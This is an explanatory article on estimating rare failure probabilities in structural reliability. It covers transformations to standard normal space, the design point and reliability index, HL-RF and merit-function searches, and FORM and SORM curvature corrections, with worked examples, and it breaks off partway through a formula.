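# Design-point methods for estimating rare failure probabilities: FORM, SORM and importance sampling

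## What is the design point, and why look for it?

Structural reliability is the branch of engineering concerned with the chance that a structure such as a bridge, dam or offshore platform will fail, when its future loads, exact material strengths and exact dimensions are unknown. Engineers describe each uncertain quantity by a probability distribution and ask how probable the combinations that cause failure are in total. For a sound structure this probability is very small, and calculating it directly takes a lot of computing. The design point makes it possible to estimate the probability with much less. Roughly speaking, it is the least extreme combination of unfavorable values that still causes failure. In well-behaved cases most plausible failures lie close to it, so an engineer who has found it can estimate their probability from a small number of runs of a computer model.

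### The failure probability and the cost of counting

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the random inputs. A limit-state function g turns them into one number, positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails. The textbook case has two inputs, a strength R and a load S, with g = R − S. The inputs with g(x) ≤ 0 make up the failure region, and the surface g(x) = 0 that encloses it is the failure boundary. If f(x) is the joint probability density of the inputs, the failure probability is the integral of that density over the failure region:

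P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

The same methods apply to any problem that can be stated with limit-state functions, not only to structures (Der Kiureghian, 2022, *Structural and System Reliability*). P depends on f as much as on g, and f is someone's model of the inputs. Der Kiureghian treats a probability in engineering as the assigning engineer's degree of belief, which depends on the information and models available. On that view, it makes little sense to speak of "the" failure probability of a bridge without naming the distribution behind it.

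The integral seldom has a closed form. *First Order and Second Reliability Methods* (Du, 2005) gives the reasons: there are many inputs, the density and the boundary are both complicated, and g is often a black box, such as a finite-element program, that takes significant computing time to evaluate. With ten inputs, a grid of ten values per input needs ten billion evaluations.

Plain Monte Carlo simulation avoids the grid. One draws N independent sets of inputs from f, runs the model on each, counts the failures and divides by N. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability P, so the estimate has mean P and variance P(1 − P)/N. Its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore

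√((1 − P)/(NP)).

Estimating a failure probability of P = 10⁻⁶ with a 10% error takes about N = 10⁸ runs of plain Monte Carlo, of which about a hundred will be failures. This takes about three years at one second per run, and more than eleven thousand years at one hour per run. Someone who stops after a million runs has a 37% chance of having seen no failures. A major advantage of the method is that the required N doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But nearly every run lands in the safe region and adds almost nothing to the estimate, so it would help to know in advance where in the input space the failures are.

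### Standard normal space

Finding the design point requires a measure of distance, but there is no sensible way to measure distance between the raw inputs. A load in kilonewtons and a length in metres have no common scale, and one input may have a far heavier tail than another. Engineers therefore first transform the inputs x into a vector u whose components are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The space of u is called standard normal space.

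For a single input x, the transformation matches cumulative probabilities. If F is the cumulative distribution function of x and Φ is that of the standard normal distribution, then u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)). For example, an exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds 5 with probability 0.0067, and a standard normal variable exceeds 2.47 with the same probability, so x = 5 maps to u = 2.47. When x is normal, the formula reduces to subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

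Dependent inputs take more work. Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952, reprinted 2011), gave a general method, with statistical tests of fit in mind and no thought of bridges. It handles the inputs one after another, each time using the distribution of the next input given the values of those before it:

u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)), u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁)), u₃ = Φ⁻¹(F₃(x₃ | x₁, x₂)), and so on.

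Rosenblatt's original transformation produces uniform variables, and the outer Φ⁻¹ makes them normal. For two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the second line becomes u₂ = (x₂ − ρx₁)/√(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, the point x = (1, 1) maps to u = (1, 0.58). The second coordinate shrinks because a high second input is less surprising once the first is known to be high.

The Rosenblatt transformation needs the full joint distribution, and *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that the conditional distributions are often difficult to compute. In many projects they aren't available, and the engineer has only a distribution for each input (the marginals) and a table of correlations. The Nataf transformation works from these. It first converts each input on its own by zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), then assumes that the resulting z are jointly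 normal, and finally removes their correlation by a linear map. The first step changes the correlations, so those of the z differ slightly from those of the x. In the course notes *Topics in Structural Reliability*, Song obtains the z correlations from a correction factor that Liu and Der Kiureghian tabulated for pairs of distribution types.

In the middle step, Nataf assumes a Gaussian copula, the dependence pattern of the multivariate normal, because marginals and correlations alone do not determine a joint distribution. Under that pattern, very extreme values of two inputs seldom coincide unless the correlation is close to perfect. If real storms bring extreme wind and extreme waves together, a Nataf model fitted to the ordinary correlation may underestimate the failure probability, and no later step will correct the error. When the dependence is Gaussian, Nataf and Rosenblatt are equivalent,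 as *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) states. The OpenTURNS software, described in *Open TURNS* (2015), uses Nataf for a Gaussian copula, a generalised form of Nataf for other elliptical copulas, and Rosenblatt for everything else.

Transforming the variables to standard normal space only relabels the points, so it changes the shape of the boundary but not the failure probability. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) gives a Nataf example in which the limit-state function 7 − z₁ − 2z₂ has a straight boundary that becomes strongly curved in standard normal space.

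In return the density becomes as simple as it could be. Independent variables have a joint density equal to the product of their separate densities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

φₙ(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−(u₁² + … + uₙ²)/2).

The sum in the exponent is the squared distance from the origin, so the density depends only on that distance. All points on a sphere around the origin have equal density, and the density falls very fast as the radius grows. A point at distance 4 has about one thirty-third of the density of a point at distance 3.

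### The design point and the reliability index

Suppose the origin, where every input takes its median value, is safe. The design point u* is the point of the failure region nearest to it, and the reliability index β is its distance:

β = ‖u*‖ = the minimum of ‖u‖ over all u with g(u) ≤ 0.

Since density depends only on distance, u* is also the failure point with the highest density in these coordinates, which is why many authors call it the most probable failure point.

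When the failure boundary is flat, β alone determines the failure probability. Rotating the axes does not change the standard normal density, so we can point the first axis at u*. Failure then means that a single standard normal variable exceeds β, which has probability exactly Φ(−β) in any number of dimensions. The first-order reliability method (FORM) uses Φ(−β) as an approximation when the boundary is only roughly flat.

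The failures also lie close to the boundary. For the flat case, Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, give the average distance from the origin along the direction of u*, given that failure occurs, as φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the one-dimensional normal density. At β = 3 this is 3.28, so the average failure is only 0.28 standard deviations past the boundary. They focus on the severity of failure, which the design point does not describe because it marks only the onset. Two structures with the same failure probability can differ in how badly they fail.

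Take some numbers from the Aalborg University lecture notes of Sørensen (2004), *Structural reliability*. Strength R and load S are independent and normal, with means 3.5 and 2 and standard deviations 0.25 and 0.3. In standard normal coordinates R = 3.5 + 0.25u₁ and S = 2 + 0.3u₂, so that

g = R − S = 1.5 + 0.25u₁ − 0.3u₂.

The boundary is a straight line, and its nearest point to the origin is u* = (−2.46, 2.95), at distance β = 1.5/√(0.25² + 0.3²) = 3.84. In physical units, strength and load both equal 2.885 at this point, with the load almost three standard deviations above its mean and the strength about two and a half below. The failure probability is Φ(−3.84) ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. Monte Carlo would need about 1.6 million runs to estimate it to within 10%. An engineer can also see from u* that the load contributes slightly more than the strength to a typical failure, which the probability alone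 would not show. For a more realistic problem, the chance that a river's yearly maximum level exceeds 58 metres, *Open TURNS* reports β = 3.04 and a FORM estimate of 1.19 × 10⁻³.

### How the index came to be a distance

The formula 1.5/√(0.25² + 0.3²), which is the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, predates the geometric interpretation. It goes back to Cornell's *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (1969). Cornell wanted a format for building codes that used only means and familiar measures of spread, so that practising engineers could grasp it easily. This format also avoided full probability distributions, which were hard to justify from the data of the time and even harder to compute with.

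When g is a curved function, its mean and standard deviation are no longer simple to obtain, and the usual remedy was to replace g by its linear approximation at the mean of the inputs. That is where the defect shows. The condition R ≤ S is the same physical event as ln(R/S) ≤ 0, provided strength and load are positive. At the mean, the logarithmic version has the value ln(3.5/2) = 0.560, and its approximate standard deviation is √((0.25/3.5)² + (0.3/2)²) = 0.166. The index comes out as 3.37 instead of 3.84. Other ways of writing the condition give other values still:

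| Failure condition | Index from linearising at the mean | Φ(−index) |
|---|---|---|
| R − S ≤ 0 | 3.84 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R³ − S³ ≤ 0 | 3.53 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ln(R/S) ≤ 0 | 3.37 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| (R − S)³ ≤ 0 | 1.28 | 0.10 |

The structure and the inputs are identical in all four rows. The last row applies a result from Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), who show in *Structural Reliability Methods* that cubing any limit-state function cuts this index to exactly a third. They add that the factor remains one third however small the standard deviations become, so the error does not come from linearising too crudely.

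Strengths and loads are often closer to lognormal than to normal, which is some reason to prefer the logarithmic version. If R and S are lognormal with the same means and standard deviations, the exact failure probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly five times the normal figure. But an analyst should choose the input distributions explicitly, not through the algebraic form, and the lognormal argument does not support the version with cubes. Ditlevsen and Madsen are fairly relaxed about the early practice because engineers used these indices mainly to compare similar designs under one fixed formula, where a consistent distortion did little harm. The distortion became a problem when people wanted to compare reliability across different kinds of structure.

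Ditlevsen drew attention to the problem in the early 1970s, and Hasofer and Lind solved it in 1974 by defining the index as the distance from the origin to the boundary in standardised coordinates. For a flat boundary, this distance equals the old index, mean over standard deviation, as Freudenthal had shown in an example in 1956. The distance still makes sense when the boundary is curved, and it depends only on the set of points where g = 0, so rewriting g without changing that set does not alter it. All four rows of the table describe the same line, so all four have a Hasofer–Lind index of 3.84. According to Der Kiureghian, Ang and Cornell published the full development of the mean-based method four months after Hasofer and Lind's paper, also in 1974, and conceded in a closing discussion that it lacked this invariance.

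Hasofer and Lind still used only means and covariances, so they only shifted, scaled and decorrelated the inputs. Later analysts used the full distributions, through the Rosenblatt or Nataf transformation. In the lognormal case this gives β = 3.44 however the failure condition is written. Φ(−3.44) matches the exact probability because the boundary R = S is a straight line in the logarithms.

### In what sense "most probable"?

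TU Delft's workbook page *First-Order Reliability Method (FORM)* defines the design point as the point on the boundary where the density of the original variables is highest. For jointly normal inputs, this is also the boundary point nearest the origin in standard normal space, but in general the two can differ. A change of coordinates multiplies the density by a local stretching factor, the Jacobian determinant, and the peak can move if this factor varies along the boundary.

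As an extreme example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1, and let failure mean x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10. Their joint density is exp(−(x₁ + x₂)), which equals e⁻¹⁰ everywhere on the boundary, so in the original units no boundary point is more probable than any other. In standard normal space there is one nearest point, at x₁ = x₂ = 5, with β = 3.49. The failure probability is the same in both spaces, but the phrase "most probable failure" has meaning only once the coordinates are specified. Even in standard normal space, the design point can depend on how Rosenblatt's method is applied. The method allows k! orders of conditioning for k inputs, and if the inputs are not jointly normal, a different order may shift the design point and change β, although P stays the same.

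### A running example

A two-dimensional limit-state function is enough to exhibit most of what can go right or wrong with the design point:

g(u) = 3 − u₁ − (κ/2)u₂²,

where u₁ and u₂ are already independent standard normal variables. One may think of u₁ as a load and of u₂ as a misalignment which, for positive κ, does harm in either direction. The boundary is the curve u₁ = 3 − (κ/2)u₂². It passes through (3, 0) for every κ, and κ is its curvature there, positive when the curve bends towards the origin and negative when it bends away. At κ = 0 it is the straight line u₁ = 3.

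Ditlevsen and Madsen criticize the geometric index for giving the same value to all boundaries that touch at a common nearest point, as the boundaries in this family do. At κ = 0.2 the failure region contains everything beyond the straight line plus two widening flanks, so failure is more probable than at κ = 0. But the nearest failure point is still (3, 0), so β is still 3.

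## How is the design point found?

Finding the design point is an optimisation problem: minimise the distance ‖u‖ subject to g(u) = 0. The constraint can be an equality because the origin is safe, so any path from there into the failure region crosses the boundary first. General-purpose optimisers can solve this problem, but evaluating g often takes a lot of computation. Engineers therefore prefer a specialised algorithm that often finishes in about ten steps.

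### The condition at the nearest point

Picture a sphere around the origin that grows until it first touches the failure boundary. At the point of contact, the sphere and the boundary share a tangent plane. The radius u* is perpendicular to that plane, and so is the gradient ∇g (the vector of partial derivatives of g), because a gradient is always perpendicular to the surfaces on which its function is constant. The two vectors are therefore parallel. They point in opposite directions, since g falls on the way out from safety into failure:

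u* = −β · ∇g(u*)/‖∇g(u*)‖, with g(u*) = 0.

Lagrange's method gives the same answer. Setting the gradient of ½‖u‖² + λg(u) to zero gives u = −λ∇g, and comparing lengths shows that λ = ‖u‖/‖∇g‖.

Ditlevsen and Madsen state the gradient condition as necessary, but it is not sufficient. The boundary must also bend towards the origin less sharply than the sphere of radius β. With n inputs, this means that each of the boundary's n − 1 principal curvatures κᵢ must satisfy βκᵢ < 1. Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues (2023) make the equivalent assumption for rare events in randomly forced physical systems in *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems*. The running example violates this requirement at κ = 0.5. The point (3, 0) still meets the gradient condition, but βκ is 1.5, and the nearest failures are (2, 2) and (2, −2), at distance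 2.83.

### The HL-RF iteration

The gradient condition can't be solved directly, because the gradient depends on the unknown point. The usual remedy is to guess a point uₖ, replace g by its linear approximation there, and solve the easy problem that results. The linear approximation is zero on a plane, and the point of that plane nearest the origin becomes the next guess:

uₖ₊₁ = [∇g·uₖ − g(uₖ)] ∇g / ‖∇g‖², with ∇g evaluated at uₖ.

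Hasofer and Lind devised this method to compute their index, and Rackwitz and Fiessler extended it to full distributions in 1978, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*. The extended method is called HL-RF. At every step, it replaces each non-normal input distribution with a normal one that has the same cumulative probability and density at the current point, as Keshtegar and Miri (2013) describe in *An Enhanced HL-RF Method for the Computation of Structural Failure Probability*. An analyst who has already transformed the inputs to standard normal space can skip this replacement.

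For the running example, ∇g = (−1, −κu₂). Take κ = 0.2 and start from (0, 1). There g = 2.9, ∇g = (−1, −0.2), ∇g·u = −0.2 and ‖∇g‖² = 1.04. The factor in front of the gradient is (−0.2 − 2.9)/1.04 = −2.981, so the next point is (2.981, 0.596). Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Distance ‖u‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.981 | 0.596 | 3.040 |
| 2 | 2.993 | 0.357 | 3.014 |
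| 3 | 2.997 | 0.214 | 3.005 |
| 4 | 2.999 | 0.128 | 3.002 |

Each step multiplies the sideways error u₂ by about βκ, which is 0.6 here. At a small sideways distance u₂ from the design point, the boundary has turned through an angle of about κu₂. The algorithm drops a perpendicular from the origin to the tangent plane at that point, which is about β away, so the foot of the perpendicular lands about βκu₂ to the side. In higher dimensions, the error along each principal direction shrinks separately, with factor βκᵢ. The error in the distance depends on the square of the sideways error, so each step multiplies it by about 0.36.

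The search converges very quickly when the boundary is nearly flat or close to the origin. Ditlevsen and Madsen work through an example by hand in which the boundary is a parabola and the reliability index is only 0.136. The error falls by a factor of about thirty at each step, and the index settles to four decimal places after two steps.

When HL-RF starts from the origin, its first step has length g(0)/‖∇g(0)‖. For normal inputs, this length equals the older mean-based reliability index, which changes when the same failure condition is written in a different form. Further steps remove this dependence. With the condition written as ln(R/S) ≤ 0, the distance from the origin is 3.37 after the first step, 3.86 after the second and 3.84 after the third, which is the correct distance to the design point.

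### When the iteration goes round in circles

The errors shrink to zero only if βκ lies between −1 and 1. If βκ is above 1, the point isn't a nearest point anyway. A value below −1 is a bigger problem, because the iteration moves away from a genuine design point.

If κ = −0.5 in the running example, the boundary bends away from the origin, the only design point is (3, 0), and βκ = −1.5. Starting from (0, 1), the iterates soon alternate between (2, 1.155) and (2, −1.155). Both points are 2.31 from the origin, so the computed index stops changing even though the search has failed. The version of HL-RF that Keshtegar and Miri list ends when the index changes by less than a millionth. Here it would return β = 2.31 and a failure probability nearly eight times Φ(−3), from a point where g = 1.33, which is not on the boundary. Song instead tests whether g is close to zero and whether u is parallel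 to the gradient, and this cycle fails both tests.

Such cycles occur in fairly ordinary problems. Keshtegar and Miri ran HL-RF on a quadratic formula in four random inputs that earlier researchers had fitted to the analysis of a pipeline. The index alternated between 1.050 and 1.154, while the correct value is about 1.33. In *An Iterative Two-step Lagrangian-based Method for Evaluation of Structural Reliability Index*, Roudak, Karamloo and Shayanfar (2022) present nine problems on which HL-RF never converges, four of them simple polynomials in two normal variables. They explain that in some cases the gradient at one point sends the search to a second point, and the gradient there sends it back. They chose the nine problems to demonstrate a new method, so we can't infer from them how often HL-RF fails to converge in practice.

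### Shortening the step

The full HL-RF step often points in a useful direction but goes too far. At κ = −0.5, taking half the step changes the factor from −1.5 to −0.25, and the iteration converges quickly. An algorithm therefore needs a test for whether a step is too long. Distance from the origin is not enough for this test, because the search must usually move away from the origin to reach the boundary.

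Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, solved this in 1995 with a merit function, a single score that combines distance with violation of the constraint:

m(u) = ½‖u‖² + c|g(u)|.

Write d for the full HL-RF step from u, that is, the proposed new point minus the current one. They prove that m decreases at first along d whenever

c > ‖u‖/‖∇g(u)‖.

The proof is short. Away from g = 0, the slope of m along d is

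∇m·d = −[‖u‖² − (u·∇g)²/‖∇g‖²] − |g| · [c ± (u·∇g)/‖∇g‖²],

where the sign is that of g. The first bracket is the squared length of the part of u perpendicular to the gradient, so it can't be negative. The second is positive because the term after c is never larger in size than ‖u‖/‖∇g‖. The slope vanishes only where g = 0 and u is parallel to the gradient, which are the two conditions derived above. The authors recommend raising c gradually during the search while keeping it above the threshold.

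A short enough step thus always lowers m, and the Armijo rule, a standard device in optimisation, picks the length. One fixes two numbers a and b between 0 and 1, tries step sizes s = 1, b, b² and so on, and accepts the first that satisfies

m(u + sd) ≤ m(u) + a·s·(∇m·d).

The decrease must be at least a fixed fraction of what the slope predicts. Otherwise, an algorithm could keep making ever smaller improvements and stall.

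The rule breaks the cycle at κ = −0.5. With c = 4, both (2, 1.155) and (2, −1.155) have merit 8, so the full step between them does not reduce the merit. Half a step leads to (2, 0), where the merit is 6, and the next full step lands exactly on the design point, where the merit is 4.5.

Song gives a more complicated example, g = 0.5x₁² − x₂ + 3 sin(2x₁), with correlated inputs whose means are 5 and 3. The full first step raises g from 7.87 to 12.68, away from failure, because the sine term makes the local slope a poor predictor of g over that distance. Half the step lowers g to 7.42, and the algorithm accepts it.

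Zhang and Der Kiureghian tested their method on the pipeline formula and on an elastic plate whose stiffness varies randomly from place to place. They too found that the original HL-RF fails on the pipeline formula. They compared their method with a modified HL-RF that Liu and Der Kiureghian had published in 1991, not with the original. The modified version also controls the step size, but its merit function contains the gradient, and nobody had proved that the search direction reduces that function.

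| Problem | Method | Steps | Evaluations of g | Evaluations of ∇g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 4 inputs | Improved | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| Pipeline, 4 inputs | Modified (1991) | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Plate, 20 inputs | Improved | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Plate, 20 inputs | Modified (1991) | 16 | 21 | 21 |

Both methods reached the same indices, 1.35 for the pipeline and 3.27 for the plate. The new method mainly reduces the number of gradients needed. On the pipeline, it needed slightly more evaluations of g but less than half as many gradients, because testing a trial point requires only g. Two problems are a small sample, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

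The paper calls its algorithm "globally convergent", meaning that, for differentiable g, the search reaches a point satisfying the gradient condition from any start. It also calls such a point a solution of the minimum-distance problem, which is too strong because the point may not be the nearest failure point. At κ = 0.5, a search started at the origin steps to (3, 0) and stops there, though failures exist at distance 2.83. *A robust, high-order implicit shock tracking method* (2021), which uses a merit function of the same form to compute high-speed flows, claims only convergence to a "first-order critical point". *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) recommends searching from several starting points, which gives some protection against missing a nearer failure point.

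### What a gradient costs

Every step of the search needs the gradient of g, and in large problems most of the computing goes into finding it. The simplest method is finite differences, which runs the model at u, changes one input slightly, runs the model again, and divides the change in g by the change in the input. This works with any simulator but takes n + 1 runs for n inputs. The change in the input must be small enough that the curvature of g doesn't distort the estimate, but large enough that the simulator's numerical error doesn't hide the change in g.

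Counted this way, the pipeline search takes 45 runs with the improved method and 75 with the modified one. The search for the plate, which has twenty inputs, takes 88 and 441 runs respectively.

*Finite Element Reliability Methods in Earthquake Engineering Practice* (Haukaas, 2004) gives a larger example, a steel truss with 392 random inputs for the stiffness and strength of its members, their cross-sections and the positions of the joints. The truss counts as failed if its top moves sideways by more than 500 mm. The search found the design point, at β = 1.89, with seven evaluations of g and its gradient. The first step overshot badly because the truss behaves almost linearly at the starting point and yields later, and the Armijo rule rejected three trial points.

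With finite differences, those seven evaluations would have taken 2,751 runs. Haukaas's own sampling puts the failure probability at 0.045, which plain Monte Carlo could estimate to within 10% in about 2,100 runs, fewer than the search meant to replace it. For a probability of one in a million, plain Monte Carlo would need a hundred million runs, so a 2,751-run search would save nearly all of that work, even with finite differences.

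Haukaas avoided finite differences by differentiating the finite-element equations and solving for the derivatives alongside the response. This direct method is faster and more accurate, but someone has to write the derivative code, and the amount of computation still grows with the number of inputs.

The adjoint method removes that growth. Suppose a simulation advances its state by xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ) + σuₖ, where uₖ is the random input at step k, and g depends on the final state x_N. The program first runs forward and stores the states. It then works backwards, starting from p_N = ∇g(x_N) and computing

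pₖ = F′(xₖ)ᵀ pₖ₊₁.

The vector pₖ measures how sensitive g is to the state at step k, and the derivative with respect to the input uₖ is σᵀpₖ₊₁. A single backward pass therefore gives all the derivatives, and it takes a small multiple of the computation for one run, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (2018) explains that this is because the backward variable has as many components as the system's state, regardless of how many random parameters there are. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, generates the same calculation from the program's code.

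Schorlepp and colleagues use the adjoint method on a system with two state variables, pushed by random noise at each of 2,000 time steps, so the design point is a noise history with 4,000 components. One forward and one backward solve give the gradient, which would take 4,001 runs with finite differences, and an Armijo search sets the step length. Direct simulation took about twelve million runs to produce a hundred failures. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (2020) uses the same approach to find the most likely sea-floor movement that would cause an extreme tsunami. In *Finite element structural response sensitivity and reliability analyses*, Barbato and Conte (2006) also rate gradient-based optimisers as the most effective choice for structures with many random inputs, provided the derivatives can be computed efficiently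 and precisely.

The adjoint method's backward pass needs the stored states, which may not fit in memory for a three-dimensional fluid. A program can save memory by keeping only some of them and recomputing the rest, but this takes longer. The derivatives must also exist. Haukaas points out that common steel models switch abruptly from elastic behaviour to yielding, which makes the gradient jump, and replaces them with models that change smoothly. In long simulations, the derivatives can also become too large to be useful.

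If a simulator offers no derivatives, an analyst can fit a simple formula to a batch of runs and search that instead. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) does this for soil slopes whose strength varies randomly from place to place, using 500 solutions from a neural network trained to satisfy the equations of soil mechanics. With a linear formula, HL-RF needs only one step. The formula may be wrong near the design point, where ordinary samples are scarce, so the paper checks its design points with both the network and a conventional finite-element program. Both placed the points within 2% of the failure boundary.

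### Working backwards from a target

A building code or a client often prescribes a reliability index βₜ, and the designer has to work out how strong a beam must be, or what displacement limit a structure can meet, to achieve it. If g contains an adjustable parameter θ, this inverse problem is to find the θ for which the design point lies at distance βₜ from the origin.

For two independent normal variables a formula is enough. In the strength-and-load example, raising the index from 3.84 to 4.5 takes a mean strength of 2 + 4.5 × 0.3905 = 3.76 instead of 3.5. In general one could guess θ, search for the design point, adjust θ and search again, but Zhang and Der Kiureghian solve for both at once. They linearise g in u and θ together, which gives the full step

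uₖ₊₁ = −βₜ ∇g/‖∇g‖,

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + [∇g·uₖ − g + βₜ‖∇g‖]/(∂g/∂θ),

where ∇g contains only the derivatives with respect to u. The first line puts the new point on the sphere of radius βₜ, and the second adjusts the parameter so that the linearised boundary passes through it.

Their test function is g = exp(−θ(u₁ + 2u₂ + 3u₃)) − u₄ + 1.5, with target βₜ = 2. Starting from θ = 0.1 and all four inputs at 0.2, the algorithm gives θ = 0.463, 0.392, 0.366 and 0.367. For the elastic plate, where a displacement limit of 0.19 cm had given an index of 3.27, they searched for the limit that would give 3.0 and found 0.172 cm after five steps. A merit function again controls the step size, but here they couldn't show that its minimum coincides with the solution, so the inverse algorithm has no convergence proof and they rely on extensive numerical tests instead.

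To check only whether a given design meets the target, an engineer can search the sphere of radius βₜ for the smallest value of g. If that value is positive, every point on the sphere is safe, and the design passes unless an isolated pocket of failure lies inside the sphere. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) contrasts this inverse search with the usual search for the nearest point on the boundary. The inverse search is simple to program because it is confined to a sphere. For example, the algorithm in *A Novel Reliability-based Robust Design Multi-objective Optimization Formulation Applied in Chemical Engineering* (2020) moves downhill in g and then rescales the new point to length βₜ.

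Such searches can also run inside a larger optimisation that finds the cheapest design meeting a limit on the failure probability. *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020) treats this as two nested problems, where the outer one chooses the design and the inner one finds its most probable failure. Solving the outer problem requires derivatives of the estimated probability with respect to the design. When the estimate includes a second-order correction, the paper uses automatic differentiation to compute them, because the optimisation may not converge if they are inaccurate.

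## How accurate are FORM and SORM when the failure boundary is curved?

A successful search returns the design point u*, its distance β from the origin and the gradient of g there. FORM turns these into a probability without running the model again. The second-order reliability method (SORM) also uses the curvature of the boundary at u*, and measuring that curvature usually takes extra model runs.

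### FORM and the tangent plane

Close to the design point, g is roughly equal to its linear approximation. Since g(u*) = 0 and the gradient points straight back at the origin, the approximation is

g(u) ≈ ‖∇g(u*)‖ · (β − α·u), with α = −∇g(u*)/‖∇g(u*)‖ = u*/β.

The vector α has length 1 and points from the origin to u*. The linearised system fails when the standard normal variable α·u reaches β, which has probability exactly Φ(−β), so the only error comes from replacing the boundary with a plane. In the running example β is 3, so FORM gives 1.35 × 10⁻³ whichever way the boundary curves. As *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) points out, FORM overestimates the failure probability if the failure region is convex, because the half-space beyond the plane then contains the whole region.

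### Breitung's formula

In *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals*, Breitung (1984) used Laplace's method to derive the standard correction for curvature. The method estimates an integral from the region near the integrand's peak, where it replaces the exponent with a quadratic.

Rotate the axes so that v runs along the line from the origin to u*, and w₁, …, wₙ₋₁ run sideways along the boundary's principal directions. Near u* the boundary is

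v = β − ½(κ₁w₁² + … + κₙ₋₁wₙ₋₁²).

The squared distance from the origin, which determines the density, is v² plus the sum of the wᵢ². On the boundary this comes, to second order, to

β² + (1 − βκ₁)w₁² + … + (1 − βκₙ₋₁)wₙ₋₁².

On a flat boundary every coefficient would be 1, and the density would fall off sideways like a normal curve with variance 1. On the curved boundary the variance in direction i is 1/(1 − βκᵢ), so the curve is wider by a factor (1 − βκᵢ)^(−1/2). Behind the boundary, the density falls with depth at about the same rate in both cases, roughly as exp(−β × depth). The curved region therefore holds more probability than the half-space by the product of these factors:

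P ≈ Φ(−β) · ∏ (1 − βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

Many texts, including Du's, write 1 + βκᵢ because they count curvature as positive when the boundary bends away from the origin. An analyst who mixes up the conventions will correct FORM in the wrong direction.

In the running example with κ = 0.2, 1 − βκ is 0.4 and the correction factor is 1.581. SORM and numerical integration both give a failure probability of 2.13 × 10⁻³, which FORM underestimates by more than a third.

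The formula has since appeared outside structural engineering. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) derives it for power grids from large-deviation theory, the mathematics of very unlikely events. When the uncertain inputs follow a mixture of normal distributions, the paper calculates the probability for each component and adds the results.

### Where the formula breaks down

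As κ approaches 1/3 in the running example, 1 − βκ approaches zero and the formula's estimate goes to infinity, while the true probability rises only to 3.41 × 10⁻³. At κ = 0.3 the formula gives 4.27 × 10⁻³ and the true value is 3.00 × 10⁻³. At κ = 0.33 the formula gives 13.5 × 10⁻³ and the true value is 3.36 × 10⁻³.

The exact squared distance of a boundary point in this example shows what goes wrong:

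9 + (1 − 3κ)u₂² + (κ²/4)u₂⁴.

Laplace's method drops the last term, which is the fourth-power one. At κ = 1/3 the middle term vanishes as well, so the approximate density is constant along the whole boundary and its integral is infinite. The dropped term makes the true density fall, though more slowly than usual. For κ above 1/3, the design point splits into two.

### What "asymptotic" means here

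The ratio of Breitung's formula to the true probability tends to 1 as the failure region recedes from the origin, with all distances growing by the same factor. If all distances double, β doubles and every curvature halves, so the products βκᵢ stay fixed. The OpenTURNS documentation page *SORM* accordingly states the formula with the curvatures of the region after shrinking it until its nearest point lies at distance 1.

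The formula's error can shrink slowly as β grows. With βκ fixed at 0.9, the formula is 42% too high at β = 3, 24% too high at β = 6, and still 2.5% too high at β = 30, where the probability is around 10⁻¹⁹⁷. If κ is fixed instead, the formula doesn't improve as β grows, and with κ = 0.2 it diverges at β = 5.

FORM's relative error depends mainly on the products βκᵢ, so it persists however far the failure region recedes. At βκ = 0.9, FORM underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 3.16. A tiny failure probability is therefore not a reason to trust FORM more.

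The close agreement at κ = 0.2 is also partly luck, because the error in Breitung's formula passes through zero near that value. The formula is 1.3% too low at κ = 0.1 and 42% too high at κ = 0.3.

### Refinements for moderate β

If the boundary really is a paraboloid, the probability has an exact expression. At sideways position w, failure begins at v = β − ½Σκᵢwᵢ², so P is the average of Φ(−β + ½Σκᵢwᵢ²) over independent standard normal wᵢ. Breitung's formula amounts to assuming that Φ(−β + s) grows like exp(βs). Its actual growth rate at s = 0 is φ(β)/Φ(−β), which is 3.28 instead of 3 at β = 3 and 1.53 instead of 1 at β = 1. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz put this rate into the formula in 1988:

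P ≈ Φ(−β) · ∏ (1 − κᵢφ(β)/Φ(−β))^(−1/2).

The refined formula mainly helps at small β, where Breitung's formula is least accurate. However, it overestimates the probability for every curved paraboloid, whichever way the surface bends. This is because it extrapolates the logarithm of Φ along a straight line, which gives values that are too high because the logarithm is concave. *Simple Approximations for Improving Second-Order Reliability Estimates* (1999) gives correction factors for this formula, based on the main curvature.

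Tvedt carried the expansion further and added two terms to Breitung's. Write J(t) for the product of the factors (1 − tκᵢ)^(−1/2), and i for the imaginary unit when it stands beside β. Then

P ≈ Φ(−β)J(β) − [φ(β) − βΦ(−β)] · {J(β) − J(β + 1) + (β + 1)[J(β) − Re J(β + i)]},

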